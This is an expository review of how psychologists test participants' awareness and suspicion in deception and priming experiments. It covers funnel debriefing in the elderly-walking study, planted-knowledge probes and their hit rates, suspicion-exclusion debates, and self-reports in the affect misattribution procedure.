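Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set out four requirements for a test of awareness. The table applies them to the funnel debriefing that Bargh and colleagues gave to the separate group of 19.

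| Requirement | What it means | The 1996 funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answers either. | Doubtful. Students may have had reasons to deny noticing anything, and the article gives no scoring rule. |
| Relevance | The test should target only the knowledge that could be guiding the behaviour. | Partly met. The last question is about age, but none is about walking. |
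| Immediacy | The test should take place during the behaviour, if that doesn't change it, or as soon as possible afterwards. | Met for the words, because the questions followed the sentence task at once. Not met for the walk, which these students never took. |
| Sensitivity | People should have the best possible chance of retrieving what they know, for example by seeing the same cues again. | Not met. Students had to rely on memory, and could say no if they were unsure. |

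Newell and Shanks are harsher about relevance, arguing that only the last question matters and that the others add noise to the overall score. That would be a fair objection if Bargh and colleagues had added up the answers. But they seem to have read them for any sign of awareness, in which case the extra questions gave students more chances to reveal what they had noticed.

Their more serious complaint is that the article doesn't report the answers separately for each version of the task. Students who read neutral words had no theme to notice, so their answers would show how often the questions produce false alarms. Without separate results, readers cannot tell whether the one aware student had read the old-age words.

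The forced choice in Brussels was more sensitive than the funnel but less immediate, because it came after the walk and after other questions about the sentences. Researchers often have to trade one requirement against another. Asking about the words during the sentence task, for instance, would be more immediate but would draw attention to them. In their 2014 article, Doyen and colleagues conclude that funnel debriefing as psychologists usually practise it meets none of the four requirements, and they doubt that any method indisputably meets all of them.

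### Awareness of the words or of their influence

Researchers who defend priming can reply that the pictures test the wrong thing. Students had to read the old-age words to make the sentences, but Bargh and colleagues argued in 1996 that what matters is whether people are aware that the words might influence them. Earlier experiments on how people judge others had found opposite effects depending on whether participants realised they might be influenced.

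Doyen and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that awareness of the words doesn't matter in the walking experiment, and that researchers need to show students were unaware of the link between the sentences and their walk. In their guide to priming research, Bargh and Chartrand treat an experiment as suspect if it has to exclude more than 5% of participants for reporting the correct link. The Brussels experiments narrowly pass by that standard, because 96% of students in the first and 95% of the old-age group in the second saw no link.

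The reply is right about which kind of awareness matters, but it makes the 1996 evidence look weaker. The 19 students who completed the funnel hadn't taken the walk, so they could only speculate about how the words might affect them. The evidence that walkers were unaware of the influence comes from informal questions the experimenter asked them face to face at the elevator. Orne thought that in this kind of conversation both sides would prefer not to discover too much.

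The denials in Brussels don't show unconscious influence either. In the first experiment the words had no detectable effect, so students who saw no link were probably right. In the second, some students did walk more slowly, but the experimenter's manner may have slowed them, in which case they were right that the sentences hadn't. They may even have noticed the change, since students in the old-age group whose experimenters expected slowness tended to say, when asked, that they had walked more slowly than usual. This evidence is weak, though, because the published statistics for that comparison are inconsistent with one another.

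Sher and Winkielman (2014) defend unconscious influence more broadly in their reply to Newell and Shanks. They agree that the quality of the awareness tests limits the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate the amount of evidence. They also argue that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people can use information they cannot report. Even if they are right in general, the walking experiments can support their view only if the words slow people down.

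### The walking effect in 2026

There is no longer good reason to think that elderly priming has an effect, at least not one close to the size reported in 1996. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog post by a critic of priming research, combines 15 tests from 12 studies available by 2012. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, it finds an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The 1996 effects were 1.04 and 0.79. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 students would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and two in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

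Results were already mixed before 2012. One 2011 study found an effect of 0.70, but two experiments published in 1998 had found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. Journals had published several such results as discoveries about when priming works, so few people counted them as failed replications.

Bargh offered several explanations for the failed replication in Brussels. One was that the researchers had put an old-age word in all 30 sets, which might have made the theme obvious and cancelled an unconscious effect. But the 1996 article lists 28 old-age words for its own 30 sets, so the difference was small. According to Replication Index, the Brussels researchers later ran another experiment to address his objections, and it also found no effect.

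Later evidence on priming in general is worse for the claim. In a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in studies with plans registered in advance. Those studies used many different primes and outcomes, so they don't rule out a small effect of old-age words on walking. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in a bestselling book, urged its leading researchers to settle the matter by repeating their experiments together, but the collaboration never took place. According to Replication Index, 400 participants would have given them about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40.

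## Planted knowledge and how often people admit it

In the conditioning and priming experiments, nobody knew for certain which participants had noticed something, so nobody could count how many the questions had missed. Other experiments avoid this problem by planting the knowledge. Before the session, a confederate starts a conversation and tells some people, chosen at random, what the researchers are hiding. The experimenter, who doesn't know which people were told, runs the session as usual and then asks about suspicion. The share of informed people who reveal what they know is the hit rate of the questions. Uninformed people answer the same questions, which shows how often people seem aware without having been told.

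### Early experiments

Blackhart, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research*, summarise earlier experiments with planted knowledge, and in most of them almost no one admitted having it. In Levy's 1967 experiment, 1 of 16 informed participants admitted having heard about the study beforehand. Nobody did in McMillen and Austin's 1971 experiment, or in Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008), in which a confederate told 100 participants the hypothesis that the researchers were supposedly testing. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini (1998) had a confederate give participants the answer to the task, and 1 of 81 admitted it. That last result may be more informative about cheating than about suspicion, because it is more embarrassing to admit having had the answer than to admit having heard some gossip.

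Two experiments from the same period had more success. Newberry found in 1973 that between 30% and 80% of participants lied about what the confederate had told them, so at least a fifth told the truth. They were more honest on a questionnaire than face to face with the experimenter. Newberry also tried different wordings, such as telling participants that the researchers had paid people to talk about the study and then asking whether they had heard anything. Participants could then say yes without getting anyone into trouble.

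Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) scored answers on scales instead of counting admissions. Their informed participants averaged 2.70 out of 5 for awareness and 2.40 out of 4 for admitting that they had prior information. Scores were higher when the experimenter had told participants that honest answers mattered for the scientific integrity of the study. Across studies, results range from no admissions to a majority, so suspicion probes have no single hit rate, and how often they work depends on the secret, the question and who is asking.

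### Telling 313 students that their scores would be fake

Blackhart and colleagues tested several possible improvements to suspicion probes on 624 introductory psychology students, who believed the study was about social perceptiveness. A confederate chatted with each student in the hallway outside the laboratory. The confederate told 313 of them that the researchers would give them a test and announce a very good or very bad result, and that "none of it is true". The confederate talked with the other 311 without revealing any of this.

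Inside, the students read descriptions of two people and answered questions about their personalities. The experimenter pretended to mark the answers and told each student they had scored either 54 or 18 out of 60, against an average of about 36. After a questionnaire on their mood, half the students answered the postexperimental inquiry on a computer and half in an interview with the experimenter. The researchers also offered half the students a $5 gift certificate for correctly stating the study's purpose. The researchers told everyone that their answers would not affect their course credit or the use of their data.

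Raters scored each student's answers on two scales from 1 to 5. One measured awareness, meaning any knowledge or suspicion of the deception or the study's purpose. The other measured whether the student admitted having heard about the study beforehand.

The average awareness score was only 1.78. Informed students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than uninformed ones, or about a quarter of a point. The gift certificate raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the computer by 0.28, so the way the researchers asked made slightly more difference than whether the student knew the secret.

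The experimenter then told the students the truth, and they answered a few more questions on a computer. The average awareness score rose to 2.32. Scores rose alike in both groups, so the increase can't be explained simply by informed students admitting what they had known. Informed students averaged 2.50 and uninformed students 2.14, a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. This was practically the same as before, so asking after the truth was out did not help the researchers tell the two groups apart. Some uninformed students may have had doubts all along and felt free to mention them once they knew the truth. Others may have claimed doubts they never had, so as not to look gullible. The researchers can't tell from the scores how many did each.

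The question about prior information gave a different pattern. Before hearing the truth, informed students averaged 1.21 and uninformed students 1.10. Afterwards the informed average rose to 1.62, while the uninformed average stayed at 1.07, so the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.60 standard deviations. People can easily say in hindsight that they thought something was going on, and nobody can check it, but few would invent a conversation in a hallway. Asking after the truth is revealed therefore seems to distort answers about a specific event less than answers about suspicion, although the informed students' average of 1.62 is still close to the bottom of the scale.

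### A more private and more patient inquiry

Blackhart and colleagues made it easier to be honest in their next experiment, which had 139 students. The confederate now spoke to the student in the laboratory while the experimenter was out of the room, to reduce distractions. The confederate told 69 students that they would receive a fake personality profile, and told the other 70 nothing. The experimenter gave each student a genuine score for extraversion and then falsely claimed that people of their type end up alone later in life.

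The students answered the inquiry alone at a computer and had to spend at least five minutes on it. The instructions appealed more strongly to scientific integrity, and the researchers reworded the question about prior information to sound less accusatory. Half of the students could earn an extra research credit for correctly stating the study's purpose.

This time the average awareness score was 2.99. If scores of 4 or 5 count as clearly aware, the inquiry identified 36 of the 69 informed students, a hit rate of 52%. It missed the other 33, who had heard the secret minutes earlier from someone sitting in the same room.

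Blackhart and colleagues credit the improved procedure for the higher scores. It probably helped, but the deception was also different. A stranger's prediction, based on a questionnaire, that you will end up alone is easier to disbelieve than a test score. If the story was less believable, uninformed students should also have seen through it more often.

The article doesn't report how many uninformed students scored 4 or 5, but a minimum can be calculated from the published mean of 2.99 and standard deviation of 1.64. The quantity (score − 1) × (score − 3) / 8 is at most 1 for scores of 4 or 5 and at most 0 for lower whole-number scores, so its average cannot exceed the share of students who scored 4 or 5. That average is about 0.33, which means at least 46 of the 139 students scored 4 or 5. Only 36 informed students scored that high, so at least 10 of the 70 uninformed students (14%) seemed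 clearly aware without any help from the confederate.

Admissions of prior information remained rare, with an average score of 1.44. They barely correlated with awareness scores (0.08), so students who described the deception were hardly more likely than others to say that someone had told them about it. The extra credit raised awareness scores but lowered admissions. Blackhart and colleagues suggest that students feared losing the credit if they revealed where their answer came from. If so, a reward for the right answer may encourage people to present something they heard as something they worked out.

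### Why people keep quiet

One reason people don't admit what they know is the pact of ignorance that Orne described, in which neither the participant nor the experimenter wants to lose the participant's data. Orne noticed that students often asked at the end of a session, "Did I ruin the experiment?" They seemed to care more about being useful than about how they had performed.

Blackhart and colleagues asked 456 students online about seven imagined situations in which a participant knows or suspects too much. The students rated how likely they would be to tell the experimenter, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), and how likely the average participant would be. If nobody asked, they rated themselves at 2.62 on average and others at 2.24. If they were asked on a computer questionnaire, the ratings rose to 3.49 and 3.11. The ratings were nearly as high for an interviewer or a paper questionnaire,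 so most of the increase came from being asked at all.

The students could also tick any number of worries that would affect the decision.

| Worry | Would affect me | Would affect the average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruining the study | 44% | 35% |
| Losing credit or payment | 39% | 59% |
| Getting someone else into trouble | 35% | 38% |
| Getting into trouble oneself | 31% | 42% |
| Looking like a fool | 26% | 33% |

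The students thought they would worry mainly about the science, but that other people would worry mainly about their credit. Blackhart and colleagues suspect that the students were more honest when rating other people, because it is easier to attribute a selfish motive to someone else.

These percentages are weaker evidence about silence than they appear, because each option covered worries about what would happen "if I did/did not tell". A student who would speak up because silence might ruin the study ticked the same box as one who would stay silent because speaking up might ruin it. The 44% figure fits Orne's account, but it must include some students who worried that silence might ruin the study.

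Some students gave reasons of their own: they didn't want to be a snitch, they wouldn't care enough to say anything, or they would assume that whatever happened was part of the experiment. The last is a particular problem for planted-knowledge studies, because someone who guesses that the talkative stranger works for the experimenter has no reason to report a conversation the experimenter must already know about.

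People also keep quiet when there is no informant to protect. Taylor and Shepperd observed seven students in a trial run of a study on feedback. An eighth student had cancelled, and a graduate student who knew about the deception took the empty place. When the experimenter left the room, the seven compared their results and realised that the feedback was false. None of them told the experimenter, even after being told that the study had involved deception. On the manipulation check, a set of questions on whether the feedback had registered, six of the seven had also answered as though they believed it.

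Those students also had a reason to hide that they had talked, because the experimenter had told them not to. Taylor and Shepperd suggest that they may also have wanted to protect the experiment, or feared looking foolish if they were wrong. The case can't give a general rate of concealment because it involved only seven people, all of whom could see that the others were staying silent.

Orne thought that students who became completely conscious of the experimenter's expectations would "lean over backwards to be honest", and might even bias their behaviour in the opposite direction. But the confederates in these experiments told participants the secret as explicitly as possible, and most of them still kept it to themselves.

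### How people act on knowledge they don't admit

Concealment matters more when informed participants behave differently from uninformed ones. They don't always, but *Deception in Experiments* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2008) describes several studies in which they did. In Levy's verbal conditioning experiment, participants tipped off by a confederate performed at a clearly different level from uninformed ones. The tip accounted for about 17% of the variation in performance, yet 15 of the 16 informed participants said nothing about it.

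In a 1974 experiment by Turner and Simons, participants could give electric shocks to someone who had frustrated them, with weapons in view. The more a confederate had told them about the procedure, the fewer shocks they gave. Nichols and Maner's participants, by contrast, tended to respond in ways that confirmed the hypothesis they had heard, although this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. Hidden knowledge may therefore exaggerate an effect or weaken it.

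Golding and Lichtenstein's results are the most troubling for researchers who exclude people based on what they admit. They gave participants false feedback about their heart rate, which normally changes what people say they prefer. Telling participants about the trick did not significantly change this effect overall. But participants who admitted awareness afterwards did not show the effect, while those who were unaware, or knew but didn't admit it, showed a substantial one.

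Perhaps the people who hid their knowledge also played along with the experiment. If so, removing everyone who admitted awareness would leave those people in the sample and make the effect look stronger than it was. People who had felt no effect may also have been more willing to say they had seen through the trick. In that case, the answers depended on the behaviour, not the other way round.

The same doubt applies to studies that compare people who report suspicion with people who don't. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 such studies of conformity, in which a group of confederates gives wrong answers to see whether the participant will go along with them. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies and did not conform more in any. In one study from 1966, they scored 12% for conformity, compared with 26% for the others. Suspicion may protect people from group pressure. But people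 who resisted the group may also find it natural to say that they suspected a trick, while those who gave in may not want to admit that they conformed despite their doubts.

Experimenters can remove this ambiguity by deciding in advance who will be suspicious. In a 1987 experiment, Finney told some participants that they would be deceived, and they conformed about twice as often as participants who were not told (4.1 times on average, against 1.9). This is the opposite of what the 14 comparisons would suggest. One experiment can't settle the matter, but it is a good reason not to assume that reported suspicion causes the behaviour that accompanies it.

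Knowing a study's hypothesis doesn't always change how people behave. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes experiments in which researchers told randomly chosen participants the hypothesis. This changed what participants thought the hypothesis was, but it had no detectable effect on how they shared money in a game, judged a moral dilemma or responded to an attempt to change their attitudes towards a group.

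### Correcting for an imperfect probe

If researchers know a probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate, they can estimate how many people were really aware. The people whom the questions identify are a mixture of aware people and unaware people whom the researcher has misclassified:

reported rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

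Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Suppose a researcher classifies 30 of 100 participants as aware. If the hit rate is 0.52, as in the experiment with the fake personality profiles, and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, the true rate of awareness is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.52 − 0.10), or about 48%. The false-alarm rate is an assumption, because Blackhart and colleagues did not measure it. The researcher correctly classified 25 of the 48 aware people and wrongly classified 5 of the other 52 as aware. The 70 participants analysed as unaware therefore include 23 who were aware.

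The estimated true rate depends heavily on both rates. The table shows it for a reported rate of 30%. The hit rates of 0.41 and 0.64 are the ends of the 95% confidence interval around 36 out of 69, and 0.90 represents a much better probe than any used in these experiments.

| Hit rate | No false alarms | False-alarm rate 0.05 (assumed) | False-alarm rate 0.10 (assumed) | False-alarm rate 0.20 (assumed) |
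|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 73% | 69% | 65% | 48% |
| 0.52 | 58% | 53% | 48% | 31% |
| 0.64 | 47% | 42% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 33% | 29% | 25% | 14% |

With a hit rate of 0.52 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, the corrected figure of 31% is almost the same as the reported 30%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The formula corrects only the count, so it doesn't help a researcher decide whom to exclude.

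The correction also magnifies chance variation, because dividing by 0.42 multiplies any error in the reported rate by 2.4. If 30 of 100 people seem aware, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way before the correction and about 21 points after it. Uncertainty in the two rates themselves would widen it further.

The estimate can be impossible when the assumed rates don't fit the study. In the word-search experiment by Harris and colleagues, 3 of 106 students were counted as having worked out the hypothesis. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would give a negative number of aware students, so the real rate was almost certainly much lower. With no false alarms and a hit rate of 0.52, the estimate is about 6 students. If the reported rate is higher than the assumed hit rate, the estimate exceeds 100%, so the hit rate must be too low for that study.

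### From planted secrets to noticed influences

The 52% figure applies to other studies only if people reveal other kinds of knowledge equally often, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Students who had learned the secret from a friendly stranger could not explain how they knew without giving that person away. Someone who notices for themselves that a task is full of words about old age has nobody to protect, and might admit it more often for that reason alone. The online participants who learned the hypothesis from the researchers had nothing to conceal, and what they had learned showed up in their answers.

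Other differences suggest a lower hit rate for people who notice an influence on their own. They have to find words for it, whereas an informed student only had to repeat what the confederate had plainly said. They may also not want to admit that anything influenced them. *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject* (Calder, 1970) similarly found that being told about deception affected participants' behaviour in later experiments differently from experiencing it.

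Researchers also can't be sure that every informed student was aware. Some may not have listened to the confederate, or may not have believed a stranger's story. Counting them as people the probe missed makes the hit rate look too low. A short memory test at the end of the session, after researchers have revealed the truth, could show who had absorbed what the confederate told them.

Students in the uninformed group faced a real deception, and some saw through it unaided. The 14% or more who scored as clearly aware therefore include both students who suspected correctly and false alarms. Using that figure as the false-alarm rate in the formula would count every correct suspicion as a mistake. To measure false alarms, researchers would need a separate group of students who receive honest feedback and so have nothing to detect.

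## Whether the questions create the suspicion they record

Asking people whether they were suspicious can make them suspicious. Someone who took the session at face value and then hears "Did you suspect that we were deceiving you?" may reasonably conclude that there was a deception. They may then remember something that now seems odd and say they had doubts at the time. If this happens often, suspicion probes produce many false alarms, and researchers who exclude suspicious participants discard good data.

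### How wording, answer options and order can give the answer away

*Deception in Experiments* quotes a probe that Geller and Endler used in a 1973 study of conformity: "do you feel this experiment was deceptive (involved lying) in any way?" The question raises the idea of lying but allows people to say no. A more leading version would be "At what point did you realise that the other people in the room were working for us?" Anyone who noticed nothing would have to contradict the experimenter. A neutral version might be "What did you make of the other people in the room?", followed by "Did you believe what we told you about them, or did you doubt any of it?" This makes it as easy to say "I believed it" as to admit a doubt. Wording can also push people towards denial, as in Orne's example of the question that began "You didn't realise".

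Answer options can create suspicion, just as leading wording can. If a list of possible purposes includes the true one, people may choose it even though it had never occurred to them, because it looks right when they read it or because they have ruled out the others. If the list has no "I noticed nothing" option, everyone has to claim some insight. The order of the questions can also create suspicion. Once a researcher has asked whether the feedback seemed believable, "fake feedback" is an obvious answer to a later question about the study's purpose.

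### Admitting the deception before asking

If people who report suspicion behave as though the deception had worked, they may have had no suspicions until they reached the probe. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this possibility directly by varying whether the researchers admitted to using deception before they asked about suspicion.

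In the first experiment, hearing the admission did not make participants report more suspicion. It should have if believing in a deception were enough to make people overreport their earlier suspicion, so the result counts against that idea.

An admission of deception could change what participants say they suspected without changing how much suspicion they report. Someone with a vague doubt about the instructions might hear that the feedback was false and then say they had doubted the feedback. The second experiment tested for this, and the content of participants' suspicions did not reflect the content of the admission.

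However, both experiments compared people who heard an admission with people who did not, and everyone answered a probe. If the probe alone convinces people that there was a deception, an admission adds little, and both groups may overreport suspicion equally. The second experiment makes this less likely, because people who were inventing suspicions would probably have used the details they had just heard.

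Neither experiment varied the wording of the probe, so neither rules out the possibility that a question naming a specific tactic suggests the suspicion. People who claim a suspicion after an admission have to come up with it themselves, but people asked "Did you notice that the praise was insincere?" only have to agree. Some people may have done this in the replication of the surveillance task.

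The rise in awareness scores after Blackhart and colleagues told students the truth does not necessarily conflict with the preprint, because those students had heard a full explanation and had already answered questions about suspicion once. Suggestion can still affect other reports about one's own mind. *When the Clock Lies* found that an authoritative suggestion can bias reports of when an intention began. In the kind of experiment it examines, people watch a fast-moving clock, press a button whenever they like, and report where the clock stood when they first felt the intention to move. Answers to questions about when a suspicion began may be biased in the same way.

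### Giving suspicious participants something else to find

Another approach is to accept that people will guess the study's purpose, and to prepare a wrong answer for them. Laney, Kaasa and colleagues (2007) did this in *The Red Herring technique*, a study of false memories. Critics of false-memory research had suggested that participants might simply be saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

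The researchers told 187 students at the University of California, Irvine, that the study was about personality and food preferences. The students filled in questionnaires, and a week later they received a profile that a computer had supposedly produced from their answers. Every profile contained the same three statements, such as that the student had enjoyed pizza as a young child, which the researchers chose because they would seem true to most people. The profiles of 126 students also included a false claim about asparagus. Half of these students read that they had loved it as young children, and the other half read that it had made them sick. The remaining 61 students, the control group, received only the three statements.

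The false trail suggested that the study was about obesity. The researchers put questions about dieting and unhealthy food into several questionnaires and devoted a whole questionnaire to obesity in the United States. They never stated this purpose, but a student looking for a hidden one could easily infer it.

At the end, students read that the study had used deception and that the story about personality was untrue. They were asked to guess the real purpose in their own words. The next page listed nine possible purposes, and students could not turn back to change their first answer. In their own words, 82 students (44%) named obesity or healthy eating, and only 14 (8%) described false memories. When they chose from the list, 63 (34%) picked obesity and 38 (20%) picked false memories. Of the 38 who picked false memories, 26 had not mentioned them on the previous page.

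Some of the 14 may not have suspected anything during the session either. One wrote that they had believed the cover story "up until this point", and then reasoned that the study must be about planting ideas in people's minds. The admission prompted this correct guess, which the researchers counted as possible awareness. This doesn't contradict the preprint, because Laney and colleagues asked what students thought at the time of the question, not what they had suspected earlier. An interviewer who wants to know both has to ask about each separately.

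The control group gives an idea of how much of this was guesswork. Six of its 61 members (10%) identified false memories as the purpose in at least one of their two answers, although their profiles didn't mention asparagus. Of the 126 other students, 34 (27%) did so. The claim about asparagus must have helped some of them identify the purpose, but they may not have made the connection until they saw the list.

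A false trail makes a correct answer more informative, because people who are only guessing have an obvious wrong answer to choose. In another study from the same laboratory, which asked nearly the same open question but had no false trail, 20% of participants described false memories, compared with 8% in this one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in other ways and every student in the later one saw the obesity questions.

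A drawback of the technique is that it adds a second deception. It may also distract people who had half noticed the real purpose, which would lower the hit rate. The false trail must be convincing, too. Laney and colleagues had earlier tried to make participants think a study was about gender by printing questionnaires on pink and blue paper and adding a few questions about it, but participants didn't think the colour meant anything.

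### Whether suspicious people behave differently

Identifying the study's purpose made no visible difference to the students' memories. Of those who read that they had loved asparagus, 40% came to believe it, whether they had identified the purpose as false memories (8 of 20) or not (17 of 43).

Before telling students the truth, Laney and colleagues also interviewed 41 of those whose profiles mentioned asparagus. Nine doubted that their profile was genuine, and two of them came to believe the false claim, compared with 12 of the other 32. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a sizeable effect of suspicion. The interviews and the written questions identified largely different people. Only three of the nine doubters had identified false memories in answer to the written questions, as had seven of the other 32.

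Disagreement with the profile mattered much more than suspicion. Only one of the 18 students who thought the asparagus item was wrong came to believe it, compared with 13 of the 23 who accepted it. People who remember hating asparagus have good reason to reject the story. But 15 of those 18 did not suspect a trick, and some thought they had circled the wrong number the week before. About a fifth of interviewees said they had deliberately overcorrected their later answers because the profile was wrong. A suspicion probe might miss people who react this way.

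Hertwig and Ortmann's reviews give more reason for concern. Where suspicious participants conformed less than others, the difference was usually medium to large. *Deception in Experiments* also describes a mock jury study by MacCoun and Kerr in which a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five others wondered whether it was staged. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course, and two others looked for hidden observers while they helped. If the experiment had been about helping in emergencies, the researchers would have mistaken suspicion for indifference.

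The number of suspicious participants is uncertain. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) cites a 1967 review of 88 deception studies, only 16 of which had tried to measure suspicion. The median rate in those 16 was 4%. Later studies used different criteria and typically found that between a third and two thirds of participants were suspicious.

More recent experiments have mostly found that suspicion has little effect. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes how Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch had more than 600 people play games that involved dividing money. They recorded both the suspicions participants mentioned spontaneously and those they reported when asked. Neither kind made a reliable difference to how people played, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect by more than 30 to 1.

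Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, paid online workers according to the results they reported for coin flips (927 people) or a die roll (1,209 people), so participants could earn more by lying. The stated purpose of the study had no robust effect on honesty. In the die-roll experiment, the researchers tried to make one group suspicious by telling them the study was about "Juggling Clowns". This raised suspicion, but more suspicious people did not claim higher payoffs. In the coin-flip experiment, suspicious people were 4 percentage points more likely to report a win. As with the conformity studies, this correlation can't show whether suspicion changed their behaviour.

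These findings are compatible with the older ones if suspicion matters mainly when the behaviour depends on believing the specific false claim. A participant who thinks the other people in the room are confederates has no reason to trust their answers, whereas one who doubts that a study is about juggling clowns can still earn five cents by reporting a winning coin flip. Hertwig and Ortmann similarly found that, in experiments that created suspicion on purpose, specific information about the deception tended to change behaviour, while a general warning that researchers sometimes deceive people usually did not.

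The type of task probably matters too. *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes* (Fung, Hauser and Jacobson, 2026) examined 12 tasks on judgment and decision-making with participants who were no longer naive about them. Nine gave the same significant effects as the original experiments. Telling people the true purpose did not consistently make the effects larger, although earlier work had found larger effects in tasks about how people feel. Presumably, people find it easier to report a mood they think the researcher wants than to produce a particular error of judgment.

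### Whether to exclude people who report suspicion

In a survey with Lasko, David Chester found exclusions that the published articles never explained. He thinks researchers should stop using suspicion probes to decide whose data to keep until someone has validated the probes. He told the Association for Psychological Science that they are still useful in pilot studies, where researchers want to learn how participants experience the procedure.

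Excluding people who report suspicion can distort a result even if suspicion changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose 40 of 100 participants conform and 60 resist. Then 2 of the conformers and 18 of the resisters say they suspected a trick, perhaps because it is a flattering explanation for resisting. Excluding these 20 people leaves 38 conformers among 80 participants, so the conformity rate rises from 40% to 47.5%. But if the suspicion was real and caused the resistance, keeping everyone would understate how much people conform when they believe the situation.

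Excluding suspicious participants also undermines random assignment when one group has more to notice. In the asparagus experiment, removing everyone who identified false memories excluded 27% of the students who had read the false claim but only 10% of the control group. The results barely changed, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

Chester also objects that excluding suspicious people may disproportionately remove members of groups that scientists have exploited in the past, who have good reason to distrust researchers. He gives no figures on how often this happens, but suspicion does vary for reasons unrelated to deception. Krasnow and colleagues deceived nobody, yet people they recruited through psychology departments expressed suspicion more often than those they recruited through economics departments. In the coin-flip experiment, 17% of participants reported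 a general suspicion of deception, and the rate was about the same whether the researchers had told them the true purpose or a false one. Only 4% doubted the stated purpose specifically. Excluding people based on the general question would have removed many who had correctly believed what they were told.

Barrett, Neuberg and Luce agree that the probes lack validation, but worry more about ignoring suspicion. They want journals to require a description of the probe, how the researchers scored it, and why they kept or removed particular answers. In *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, they also guide researchers through the choices they face and call for changes to funding and research training. They recommend developing scales of general suspiciousness, which could help separate people who distrust researchers in general from those who noticed something in a particular study.

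Chester has the better argument about exclusion, because an unvalidated probe can move a result in either direction and researchers usually can't tell which. But if researchers stopped asking about suspicion, they would lose information that could help validate the probes and show when suspicion matters. They can ask everyone, keep everyone in the main analysis, and report separately what happens when they remove suspicious participants under a rule they chose beforehand. Reporting the number removed from each condition and demographic group would also show whether Chester's fear is justified.

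Some researchers combine suspicious and unsuspicious participants if the two groups don't differ significantly. That is risky in small studies, where even a large difference may not reach significance. Olivier Klein suggests running a second version of the study and telling participants to act as they think the researchers expect. This check is more expensive, but it doesn't depend on anyone admitting suspicion. If these participants produce the same effect, expectations could explain the original result, although the original participants may not have acted on them.

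## Whether reports of influence are remembered or inferred

Someone who says that a message changed their mind may have noticed it happening, or they may have seen that their answer agrees with the message and inferred that the message led to it. An interviewer would hear the same report in either case. Psychologists have examined this difference closely in a dispute over the affect misattribution procedure, a task in which a picture affects how people rate something unrelated to it.

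### Rating a symbol just after a picture

Payne and others introduced the task in 2005, and *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects* (Bar-Anan and Nosek, 2012) used a typical version. A picture, a blank screen and a Chinese character appear in turn, each for a tenth of a second. Participants, who cannot read Chinese, say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. Although told to ignore the picture, they rate more characters as pleasant after a picture of a baby than after one of a snake. The usual explanation is that the picture causes a brief good or bad feeling, which people mistake for a reaction to the character.

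Researchers use the task to measure attitudes people might not admit to, such as a preference for one racial group. Payne and his co-workers thought it worked because people didn't notice the influence. Anyone who did notice could correct for it by giving the opposite answer.

Bar-Anan and Nosek tested this in four studies with volunteers from a research website. They asked people afterwards whether the pictures had influenced their ratings, and whether they had deliberately rated the pictures instead of the characters. In the table, the effect is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the share of pleasant ratings after each kind of picture and the share after a plain grey rectangle.

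| Pictures | People | Said they never rated the pictures on purpose | Effect in that group | Effect among people who said they rated the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of black and white men | 354 | 51% | 11 | 38 |
| Democratic and Republican politicians | 382 | 41% | 13 | 41 |
| Two invented characters | 533 | 62% | 13 | 32 |
| Faces of black and white men | 702 | 47% | 12 | 35 |

The last column covers only 11 to 34 people per study, but the pattern held across the whole range of answers. The correlation between reported intention and the size of the effect was 0.46 in the first study, 0.52 with the invented characters and 0.27 in the last study. Reports of having been influenced, whether on purpose or not, also correlated with larger effects (0.21 to 0.43).

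Chance could produce nearly all of the 11 to 13 points among people who denied any intention, so those points are weak evidence of unnoticed influence. Each person rated 24 characters after each kind of picture, and someone who answered at random would score about 11 points on average. This is because the measure ignores direction, so random differences either way count as an effect. Scores that keep the direction are better evidence. On those scores, people in the first two studies who said the pictures had not influenced them still favoured one group over the other by about 3 points.

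People who denied any intention to rate the pictures also answered inconsistently. In the first study, their preferences in one half of the task barely predicted those in the other half (a correlation of 0.11, against 0.83 among people who said they had rated the pictures). Bar-Anan and Nosek concluded that the task measures attitudes mainly in people who believe they rated the pictures on purpose.

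They offered two explanations. Some people may really have rated the pictures, perhaps because the characters disappeared too quickly to judge. Others may have been influenced by the pictures unintentionally and later decided that they must have rated the pictures on purpose.

### Explanations invented afterwards

People who report that the faces influenced their ratings might be inferring this from their strong opinions about the faces. Bar-Anan and Nosek tested this in their last study by showing the character for two seconds to some participants and a tenth of a second to others. The longer display reduced the effect from 18 points to 14 and made participants less likely to report influence or intention, but it didn't change their attitudes. They therefore cannot have been basing their reports on their attitudes alone.

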